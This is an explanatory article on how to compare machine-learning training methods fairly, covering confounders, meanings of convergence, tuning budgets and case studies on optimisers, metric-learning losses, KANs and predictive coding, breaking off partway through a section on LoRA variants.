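# Fair comparison of machine learning methods: matching architecture, optimiser and training before claiming that one is better

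## What can differ between two training methods besides the method

Researchers usually support a new training method by training one model with it and another with an established method, the baseline, and reporting that the first model scores higher. But the two models may also differ in size, in length of training, in how carefully the researchers chose their settings, and in luck. A comparison is fair, roughly, when none of these other differences could explain the result.

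Small savings in training language models are worth a lot of money. Several published papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains these models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested such claims against a carefully tuned baseline in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found no speedup above 1.4 times, and only about 1.1 times for the largest models they tried.

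### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture is the form of that function, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For language models, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

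Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5, a weight falls by 0.05. A learning rate that is too low wastes steps, and one that is too high makes the loss fluctuate or explode. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which stops the weights from growing large. Batch size is the number of examples or tokens in a step. A bigger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer steps from the same data.

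The learning rate usually changes during training, following a learning-rate schedule. For a language model, the schedule typically raises the rate from near zero during a short warmup and then lowers it towards the end of the run, often along a cosine curve. Planning this lowering, called learning-rate decay, requires a training horizon, which is a length of training fixed in advance in steps, tokens or epochs (passes over the data). All these settings are hyperparameters, meaning that someone chooses them before training starts, whereas the weights are learned during training.

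Two training runs can also differ by chance, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the training seed fixes these choices, and changing it gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

Researchers also split their data into three sets. They use the training set to compute gradients and the validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. They should use the test set only once, at the end, because choosing the best of fifty settings by validation score partly selects for luck, so that score overstates how well the method performs.

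### AdamW and Muon

Two optimisers will come up again and again. AdamW is the standard one for language models. For each weight $w$ it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it updates

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own scale: a weight with steady gradients of 10 and a weight with steady gradients of 0.01 both move by about $\eta$. The last term is what separates AdamW from its predecessor, Adam. A penalty on large weights used to enter Adam through the gradient, and so, as Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, explains, the division rescaled the penalty too, differently for every weight. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017),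 in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division, and the best value of $\lambda$ then depended less on the choice of $\eta$.

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on a whole weight matrix at once. It accumulates past gradients into a matrix $M$, which factors as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the update along each. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, which makes every strength about 1. According to the review *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), this is meant to help the model learn in the rare directions as well as the few dominant ones. Exact factoring would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five, according to *NorMuon* (2025), a paper on a later variant.

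Muon handles only the matrices in the hidden layers and leaves the other weights to an optimiser such as AdamW. A comparison labelled "Muon against AdamW" therefore compares a mixture with AdamW, and Wen and colleagues got better results from the mixture when they tuned a separate learning rate for each part. Two laboratories can also both report a learning rate of 0.001 for Muon and take steps of very different sizes, because some implementations rescale the update. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the entries of Muon's raw update have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). That is about 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An option in the software library PyTorch, off by default, multiplies Muon's learning rate by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$. This brings the typical size to 0.2 for any shape,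 close to AdamW's, so that users can keep the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

### Confounding

Confounding occurs when the groups being compared differ in something besides the factor under study that also affects the outcome, so the outcome alone cannot show which difference produced it. More runs average out chance variation, but a confounder is present in every run, so repetition only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, complain that papers routinely change the optimiser and the handling of data together and then report one headline gain.

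Good studies can also change several things at once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that large language models were too big for the amount of text they trained on. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. It also used a different optimiser (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text sources. The team disclosed all this and tested the optimiser changes separately, and their main evidence came from more than 400 smaller runs. If they had published only the two large models, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from the changes in size and data.

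An invented example shows how to separate such a gain into its causes. Suppose a paper reports 72.0% accuracy for a new method and 70.0% for the baseline. The new method used a larger network and trained for 20 epochs instead of 10. Its inventors also tuned its learning rate, while the baseline's learning rate came from an old paper. A sceptic now gives the baseline these advantages one at a time.

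| Run | Network | Epochs | Learning rate | Accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline as reported | small | 10 | copied | 70.0 | |
| Baseline, larger network | large | 10 | copied | 70.8 | +0.8 |
| Baseline, longer training | large | 20 | copied | 71.3 | +0.5 |
| Baseline, tuned learning rate | large | 20 | searched | 71.7 | +0.4 |
| New method | large | 20 | searched | 72.0 | +0.3 |

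The method itself accounts for 0.3 of the 2 points. The other figures depend on the order of the steps. If the sceptic had lengthened the training first, the small network might have gained 0.7 from it and the larger network only 0.6 afterwards, with the same 71.3 at the end. When changes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. The 0.3 stays the same however the first three steps are ordered, but it is the method's effect on a large, tuned network after 20 epochs. On the small network after 10 epochs, the method might add 0.9, or nothing. And if a new seed typically moves accuracy by 0.3 in either direction, one run per method cannot establish even the 0.3 gain.

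### Three meanings of "trained to convergence"

Researchers often justify the length of their training runs by saying they trained both models to convergence. Convergence can mean that the training loss has stopped falling, that validation performance has peaked, or that the planned schedule has finished, and these can happen at quite different times.

Large language models are rarely trained until the training loss stops falling. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses has a separate term because the model "is not trained to convergence", since it takes only a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Validation scores peak when further training starts to fit accidents of the training set (overfitting). They then worsen while the training loss keeps falling. A run may end before this happens. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi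 and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same text for up to four epochs, and validation loss was still falling at the end, even where text was scarcest.

The end of the schedule is the easiest point to identify, but the loss curve looks flat there partly because the learning rate has become tiny, and a run with a longer schedule could have ended lower. The opposite mistake is to treat the loss partway through a schedule as the result of a shorter run. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all its models. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that under a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens, the loss at a much earlier point is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end there. Using these intermediate losses made short training look worse than it was, and helped lead the earlier study to recommend models that were too large for their data.

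The definition of "converged" can decide which method wins. Suppose method A reaches its best validation accuracy, 74.0%, at epoch 12 of 30 and then declines to 72.0%, while method B climbs slowly to 73.5% at epoch 28 and finishes at 73.4%. A wins if each method is judged at its peak, but B wins at the end of the schedule. If convergence means that the training loss has stopped falling, and both losses are still falling slowly at epoch 30, then neither method has converged.

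### Superior, not worse, equivalent

"As good as" and "better than" are different claims and need different evidence. Let $\Delta$ be the average advantage of the new method over the baseline, in some score where higher is better, and let $m$ be a margin fixed before the experiment. The new method is superior if $\Delta > 0$. It is not worse by more than the margin if $\Delta > -m$, which is often all that needs to be shown for a method that uses fewer resources. The methods are equivalent if $\Delta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$, in which case $m$ is called the equivalence margin. These claims can overlap. With a margin of 0.5 points, a new method with a true advantage of 0.3 is both superior and equivalent to the baseline, because it is better by an amount too small to matter.

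None of these statements means anything until $\Delta$ does. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis define effects of this kind by fixing a recipe, a horizon and a metric and then averaging over seeds. In the notation of a method comparison,

$$\Delta = \text{average over seeds } s \text{ of } \big[\,\text{score}(\text{new}, s) - \text{score}(\text{baseline}, s)\,\big].$$

So each claim needs a stated quantity, a stated setting and a stated unit of repetition.

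Which method is better can depend on the quantity measured. Ranganath lists eight things that "better" can mean for an optimiser, including progress per token, progress per hour, memory and stability, and notes that they can conflict. For example, a method may make more progress per token but less per hour because each of its steps is slower. A margin also needs a unit, because half a point of accuracy is small, while half a unit of language-model loss is very large.

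$\Delta$ changes with the setting. Two methods can be equivalent after one epoch and differ greatly after twenty, and a method that uses less compute and is not worse on a small network may be much worse on a large one.

Testing a claim about training methods again requires a whole training run with a new seed, so the training run is the unit of repetition. A test set of 10,000 questions measures two finished models quite precisely, but the comparison still includes only one training run per method, which is weak evidence about how another pair would compare. Scoring the same finished model five times doesn't add training runs, so Sevetlidis and Pavlidis average repeated measurements within a seed before counting anything. Claims that two methods perform equally well need repeated runs as much as claims that one is better, since a single pair of runs can score close together by accident.

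### The Chinchilla ratio

Training length also needs a unit, and researchers usually count tokens per parameter, because a billion tokens is a long run for a tiny model and a very short one for a large model. They usually take their reference ratio from the Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They estimated 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion, which gives the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

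The reason for a constant ratio lies in the formula they fitted for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the lowest loss any model can reach, the middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks with more text. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, this small trade leaves the loss unchanged, which requires $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The two exponents are nearly equal in practice, and if they are equal then $D/N = (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$ for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives $\alpha \approx 0.35$ and $B \approx 2.85A$ as values that reproduce the rule, since $2.85^{1/0.35}$ is about 20 tokens per parameter.

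Wen and colleagues write "8× Chinchilla" for eight times this length, counting all parameters except the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). A model with 1 billion such parameters would train on 160 billion tokens. In their results, Muon was the best optimiser at the lower ratios of tokens to parameters, but two others, Kron and Soap, overtook it at 8×.

The Chinchilla ratio is a convenient unit, but it is doubtful that it holds generally. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it but warns that it came from a different model family, optimiser, tokenizer and mix of data. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio falls as compute grows. Developers also no longer aim for it. GPT-3 and Gopher had only 1 or 2 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B had about 1,900. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model for longer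 costs more, but the model then costs less to run for its many users. Among 257 published base models, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, or 52× the Chinchilla ratio. A ranking of optimisers at 1× therefore compares them at far fewer tokens per parameter than such models typically use.

### Four views of a fair comparison

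Researchers disagree about what a comparison should hold equal. A matched-settings comparison changes only the component under test. A best-against-best comparison tunes each method's hyperparameters separately, with the same tuning budget, and then compares the best configurations. An equal-resource comparison allows both methods the same compute, time, data or money, or measures how much each needs to reach the same target. In a trend comparison, researchers train models with both methods at several model and dataset sizes and check whether the gap between the methods grows, shrinks or changes sign.

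## Changing one component and holding everything else fixed

In a matched-settings comparison, a difference in score can come only from the component under test or from chance, and repeating both runs with new seeds shows how large the chance differences are. None of the other three designs allows this inference. When researchers tune each method separately, the two best configurations may differ in learning rate, batch size and weight decay as well as in method. When they give both methods the same compute, the method that uses less compute per step trains for more steps. These designs can show which combination of method and training settings works better, but not which part of the combination made the difference.

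Anyone adding a component to an existing system needs to know how much that component contributes, and so do researchers with a theory of why it works. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) point out in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that if a gain does not exist, any explanation of it must be wrong too. They had found that many of the published gains in metric learning mostly disappeared under matched conditions.

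### What has to match

In metric learning, a network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same class have embeddings that are close together. Image search and face recognition rely on this. Papers in the field usually proposed a new loss function and reported large gains over two classic ones, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, but the methods they compared often differed in more than the loss.

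The methods being compared have to use the same network. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with used the older GoogleNet. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a dataset of bird photographs, before any metric learning, the nearest match was an image of the right class for 48.7% of queries with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet, so the new method started 7.6 percentage points ahead.

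The data and preprocessing have to be the same in the code, not only in the description. Most of the papers described a simple way of cropping training images at random, but the published code for some of them used a more elaborate one that reduces overfitting. The optimiser and learning-rate schedule must also match, and so must details that seem too small to report. The code for one 2019 paper froze some of the network's normalisation settings during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, freezing them added 2 points on the bird dataset.

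Both methods also need the same rule for choosing which saved version of the model to report. Most metric-learning papers measured test-set accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. This overstates every method's accuracy, and it favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, because their highest value is further above their average.

Researchers can also give both runs the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order, which removes two sources of chance and lets them analyse the runs in pairs. Setting the same seed doesn't guarantee this, because if the new method draws one extra random number early in the program, every later draw may change. It is safer to save the initial weights and batch order and load them into both runs.

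Finally, researchers should retrain the baseline with the same code they use for the new method. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the classic losses to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images. In a batch of 32, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The same paper set an important constant in the triplet loss to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of retraining the baselines.

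Musgrave and colleagues trained 13 losses with the same pretrained network, embedding size, batch size, cropping and optimiser. They tuned only the settings specific to each loss, using validation data, and averaged ten runs. Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, but in the matched experiments accuracy hardly depended on when a loss was published. When the embeddings of four models were joined, models trained with the contrastive loss, from 2006, ranked a correct image first for 68.1% of the bird queries, and no newer loss did better. Some newer losses made small gains over it on the other two datasets, of up to 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on online products.

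### Retrained and stored baselines

Copying a baseline's score is still tempting, because retraining costs money and large collections of trained models now come with a stored accuracy for each model. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (November 2026), Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues measured how misleading this shortcut can be. They studied a technique that gives some layers of an image classifier a lower learning rate than others. They had a language model propose such changes for 25 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and selected candidates by comparing their accuracies with the stored ones. Then they retrained the unmodified versions of 19 of these networks.

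For the four networks where the search had selected a change, the retrained baseline scored 12.8 points higher than the stored one, which turned an apparent gain of 9.0 points into a loss of 3.9. For the 13 networks where the search had selected nothing, stored and retrained scores differed by only 1.4 points on average. The search caused much of this contrast because it selected for large differences, and a difference can be large either because the new model is good or because the stored baseline is too low.

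Across the 19 networks, the team fitted a line that converts one kind of gain into the other. In percentage points, it is

$$\text{gain over retrained baseline} = 0.214 \times \text{gain over stored baseline} - 1.9.$$

On this line, each additional point of measured gain corresponds to about a fifth of a point of real gain. Because of the constant term, a measured gain of 9 points corresponds to a real gain of almost exactly zero.

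The line is only a rough guide, even for these models, because the correlation behind it is 0.43 and only four of the 19 networks had a selected change. It also comes from one dataset and one training protocol, and the team advises others to recalibrate it. Larger apparent gains tended to occur with larger errors in the baseline (a rank correlation of 0.75), but part of that correlation arises because a stored baseline score that is too low increases both the apparent gain and the error. Stored scores remain useful for ranking many candidates against one baseline, since an error in the baseline shifts every difference by the same amount.

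### Giving the baseline the same extra training

Even a freshly trained baseline is a poor comparison if the new method's training starts where the baseline's stopped. *SLIM* (Zhu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to remove unneeded material from 3D lattices, the repeating cells of some lightweight structures, without changing their stiffness much. The new component was an extra loss term that penalises mistakes according to their estimated effect on stiffness. A prediction succeeded if it used less material than the original lattice and its stiffness stayed close to that of a target computed by a much slower method.

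The network succeeded on 78.37% of 906 test lattices without the new term and 90.51% with it. But the baseline had trained for 1,000 epochs from random weights, while the new model started from the baseline's final weights and trained for up to 300 more epochs, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. In an appendix, the team added a matched control that started from the same 1,000-epoch weights and used the same further schedule, learning rate, batch size, seed and checkpoint rule as the new model, but with the new term's coefficient set to zero.

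| Model | Further training | New loss term | Success rate | Material removed | Stiffness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | no | no | 78.37% | 14.54% | 0.831% |
| Matched control | yes | no | 82.78% | 15.54% | 0.749% |
| New model | yes | yes | 90.51% | 15.90% | 0.636% |

Further training alone accounts for 4.4 of the 12.1 points gained in success rate, which leaves 7.7 for the new term. Further training also accounts for most of the change in the amount of material removed (1.00 of the 1.36 points). The appendix describes the matched control as the fair test, but the paper's conclusion still credits the new term with the whole rise in success rate from 78.37% to 90.51%.

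The control removes the main confounder, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.7 points is luck. Both models used the same single seed, and the very small p-values in the appendix come from comparing two finished models on 906 lattices, not from repeated training runs. The team also tried three weights for the new term on validation data, while the control had nothing comparable to tune.

### When the new method changes the network

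A matched comparison is harder to define when the new method is a different kind of network. In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by one weight, and each neuron applies a fixed function to the sum. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own adjustable spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces. Matching the two architectures could mean using the same width and depth, the same number of parameters, or the same number of arithmetic operations.

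These requirements conflict. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, derived the counts for a single layer. If the spline has $G$ intervals and pieces of degree $K$, then, leaving out a few small terms, each connection needs

$$G+K+3 \ \text{parameters} \quad\text{and}\quad 9K(G+1.5K)+2G-2.5K+3 \ \text{operations},$$

compared with one parameter and two operations in an MLP. For $G=5$ and $K=3$, that is 11 parameters and 262 operations. At equal width and depth, the KAN therefore has 11 times the parameters and 131 times the operations. If researchers shrink it until the parameters match, it still needs about 12 times the operations. *PowerMLP* (2024) gives a similar picture, with more than 20 operations per parameter in a KAN and fewer than 2 in an MLP.

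Matching parameter counts can also change the depth. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) matched a KAN and an MLP at about 914,000 parameters. The KAN had one hidden layer, while the MLP had three to reach the same total. The KAN still used over 52.9 million operations, against 1.63 million for the MLP.

Yu and colleagues compared KANs with MLPs twice, once with equal numbers of parameters and once with equal numbers of operations. The MLPs did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of eight general machine-learning datasets in both comparisons. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the KANs seemed better at equal parameters and the MLPs at equal operations. The KANs were better at fitting seven of eight known mathematical formulas at equal parameters, but at equal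 operations they were better on two, worse on one and about the same on the other five.

"KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison" changed only the MLP's activation function, replacing it with the KAN's splines. This MLP matched or beat the KAN on every formula, so the KAN's advantage there came from its splines and not from the rest of its design. The splines did little to improve the MLP's results on images.

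The study reports the best test score reached during training, a flaw that Musgrave and colleagues had criticised four years earlier. That probably didn't cause the MLPs' wins. In the image tests, each KAN depth came in 48 combinations of width and spline settings, and each MLP depth in only 12 combinations of width and activation function, so the KANs had more chances of a lucky score.

In 2026, researchers were still matching KANs and MLPs in different ways. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly more accurate than the best KAN, but it was also much larger and deeper. The paper calls this comparison "not really fair" and also tests smaller MLPs. The best of these still had 11 hidden layers, so a parameter limit alone does not define the baseline, and researchers still have to find the best architecture within that limit. *Is the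 Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared the two on 12 datasets using KANs with roughly 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs, so any accuracy advantage for the KANs could come from their size as well as their splines.

Sometimes two methods can't be compared on closely matching architectures. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) compares predictive coding, a brain-inspired training method, with backpropagation, the standard method. For classification, both methods train the same network. For data compression, however, backpropagation needs one network to encode the data and another to decode it, while predictive coding does both with a single network.

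### Alternatives to backpropagation

Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing the error backwards through the layers, using the same weights as the forward pass. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this, and researchers have proposed learning rules that seem more biologically plausible. A matched design works well for comparing these rules with backpropagation, because different learning rules can often train the same network.

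In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested two families of such rules. Target propagation gives each layer a target activity to aim for, and feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights. The team searched by hand for network designs that suited a version of target propagation, then used those designs for every method and tuned each method's hyperparameters separately. Some alternatives came close to backpropagation on small images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random guessing would get 99.9% of the test images wrong. Backpropagation got 71.4% wrong, feedback alignment 93.1% and the best version of target propagation 98.3%.

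Backpropagation beat target propagation even though the choice of network favoured target propagation, which makes the result more convincing. The evidence against the other alternatives is weaker. Bartunov and colleagues call their scores for one variant of feedback alignment only a rough approximation, because the variant seemed to perform poorly with the narrow layers they had picked for target propagation. They also warn against ruling out target propagation on ImageNet, since years of work with backpropagation had shaped the standard ways to design and initialise image networks.

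Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, ran a larger test of predictive coding. In this method, the network first adjusts the activity of its neurons to reduce prediction errors between neighbouring layers, and only then updates its weights. The team trained several networks with both methods, searched for good hyperparameters and averaged five seeds. These are the best accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

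| Network | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.47% | 89.43% |
| VGG-7 | 88.40% | 89.91% |
| VGG-9 | 87.19% | 90.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.44% | 93.21% |

The number in each name is the network's approximate depth. A researcher who had tested only VGG-5 would have concluded that the methods perform equally well, and one who had tested only ResNet-18 would have concluded that predictive coding fails. The tie on VGG-5 slightly overstates how well predictive coding did, because its column shows the best of six variants and the other column shows the best of two.

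Later work traced much of the gap to the way researchers simulate predictive coding on ordinary computers. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, showed that the training signal is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, typically 0.01 to 0.1, at each layer it passes backward through. Even with a factor of 0.1, only a ten-billionth of the signal remains after ten layers, so the early layers of a deep network may not train at all. Their reformulation has the same solution but avoids the decay, and it performed about as well as backpropagation in tests that mirrored those of Pinchetti and colleagues. The earlier comparison had held the network and data fixed, but its simulation of predictive coding had this flaw. A matched comparison always tests an implementation of a method, so a good method can lose because it was implemented poorly.

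Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, found that predictive coding learned from fewer examples than backpropagation in small linear networks with 20 units per layer, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. In networks with eight hidden layers, the advantage was clearest when the initial weights kept the size of the signals steady from layer to layer. In another experiment, they gave predictive coding a separate learning rate for each layer and made the corresponding adjustment to backpropagation to keep the comparison fair. Researchers have also returned to larger problems, as in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026).

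### Whose settings?

The main objection to matched settings is that they tend to favour the method they were chosen for. In the metric-learning experiments, a loss called FastAP had the lowest accuracy on the bird dataset with a batch size of 32. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256, FastAP improved greatly and performed about as well as the other losses, whose results hardly changed. Methods can also have different best learning rates, so a shared rate handicaps one of them.

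Vysyaraju and colleagues compared a published schedule of layerwise learning rates with a uniform rate on six networks, and found that the better method depended on the base learning rate. In matched comparisons, the schedule won on two networks when the base rate was 0.01 and on five when it was 0.1.

Defenders of this design can reply that it measures the effect of swapping a component into one particular recipe. FastAP was worse at a batch size of 32, which is useful to know for anyone whose hardware can't handle a larger batch. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that FastAP is a worse loss in general.

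Even when only one component changes, the choice of control determines what the comparison measures. After 100 epochs on the ConvNeXt network, one layerwise learning-rate strategy finished 3.4 points above a control that used the same recipe with a uniform rate. But the strategy also lowered the average learning rate, so Vysyaraju and colleagues added a control with that lower average in every layer. The strategy beat this control by 6.4 points, which is the effect of distributing the rate unevenly. It lost by 2.4 points to a uniform control that they had tuned, using AdamW. Uneven rates therefore helped at a fixed average, but tuning the ordinary recipe produced a more accurate ConvNeXt.

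A partial remedy is to run the matched comparison twice, once with settings chosen for the baseline and once with settings chosen for the new method. If the same method performs better both times, the choice of settings is unlikely to explain the result. When researchers can run only one of these comparisons, they can choose settings that favour the method they expect to perform worse.

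## Tuning every method separately before comparing

A best-against-best comparison gives each method its own hyperparameter search with the same tuning budget. This budget limits the number of settings the search can try or the amount of compute it can use. Because each method is tuned separately, nobody has to choose which method's settings both should use. Users also learn how well each method works when properly tuned, which is usually what they want to know.

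The strongest argument for tuning each method separately is that "the same setting" often means little across methods. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) give the example of Momentum and Nesterov, two closely related optimisers that both have a hyperparameter called momentum, though Nesterov tolerates larger values of it. In less closely related optimisers, hyperparameters with the same name can have different units, so there is no particular reason to give them equal values.

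Another reason to tune every method is that inventors nearly always tune their own while developing it, and often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much this can affect a comparison. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, was then a standard language model, and newer designs had overtaken it in published results. The team used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate, weight decay and several other hyperparameters, with about 1,500 trials for a typical model. The results below are test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

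| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (designed by an automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It led NAS by 1.4, and Melis and colleagues had estimated from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 was robust. They also made small changes to how the networks were put together, so tuning was not the only cause. On a third dataset, Enwik8, the LSTM tied with the recurrent highway network.

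### A search in three phases

The study of optimisers by Wen and colleagues is a recent and much larger example. They compared AdamW with ten rivals on language models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW alone has eight hyperparameters to tune: the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, batch size, a limit on the size of the gradient, and three constants in the update rule. Trying five values of each in every combination would take 390,625 training runs. The team used coordinate descent instead, which changes one hyperparameter at a time:

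1. Start from settings close to those in the paper that introduced the optimiser.
2. Pick one hyperparameter, hold the others fixed, and train a model with each value on a list.
3. Adopt the best value if it lowers the final validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Do the same for the other hyperparameters, and keep going round until no change passes this threshold.

In one hyperparameter search for AdamW, the initial settings gave a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

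In the first phase, the team ran this search for every optimiser in six settings: the three smaller models at 1× Chinchilla, and the smallest model at 2×, 4× and 8×. In the second phase, they tuned the 300-million and 520-million models at 2×, 4× and 8×, searching only over the hyperparameters that needed retuning. They left out a hyperparameter if a single value of it appeared in near-best configurations, within 0.0064 of the lowest loss, in all six first-phase settings. This left four hyperparameters to tune for AdamW (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size) and only the learning rate for Muon.

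In the third phase, they predicted good settings for the largest model, where a full search for every optimiser would have cost too much. For each remaining hyperparameter $h$ they fitted

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

to the 12 best values found so far, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW on the 1.2-billion model at 1× Chinchilla. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss it found. They did not repeat this check for the rival optimisers, so the comparison at this size assumes that the formula works equally well for them.

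Coordinate descent can also miss good settings when two hyperparameters have to change together. If doubling both the learning rate and the batch size lowers the loss, but doubling either one alone raises it, the search rejects both changes.

### What tuning did to the claimed speedups

Several papers that claimed large speedups had trained AdamW with GPT-3's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model just by changing this learning rate. A new optimiser could therefore look twice as fast as the baseline without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors had searched for good baseline settings, and their claimed 1.4-fold speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

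The best settings also differed between optimisers. Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to choose the direction, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Part of the reason may be that each step shrinks a weight in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay, so an optimiser with a lower learning rate needs a higher weight decay for the same shrinkage. Kron needed a weight decay of about 0.5 to beat AdamW, so a comparison that fixed the value at the conventional 0.1 would have ranked Kron below AdamW.

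Even when methods are tuned equally, the result of a comparison may not hold in another training setup. The paper that introduced the Sophia optimiser tuned AdamW's peak learning rate before claiming a 2-fold speedup. But its code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. Wen and colleagues shuffled the data fully and found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

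### LoRA and its variants

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing the model's weight matrices and learning a small correction to each. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the layer turns its input $x$ into

$$h = Wx + BAx,$$

where $B$ is an $m$ by $r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r$ by $n$ matrix. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $m$ and $n$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 128, $A$ and $B$ together have about 1 million entries, or 6% of the 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the correction is zero.

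Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. PiSSA, for example, initialises $A$ and $B$ with the strongest components of $W$, and DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately. The PiSSA paper reported a gain of around 10% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the DoRA paper reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning.

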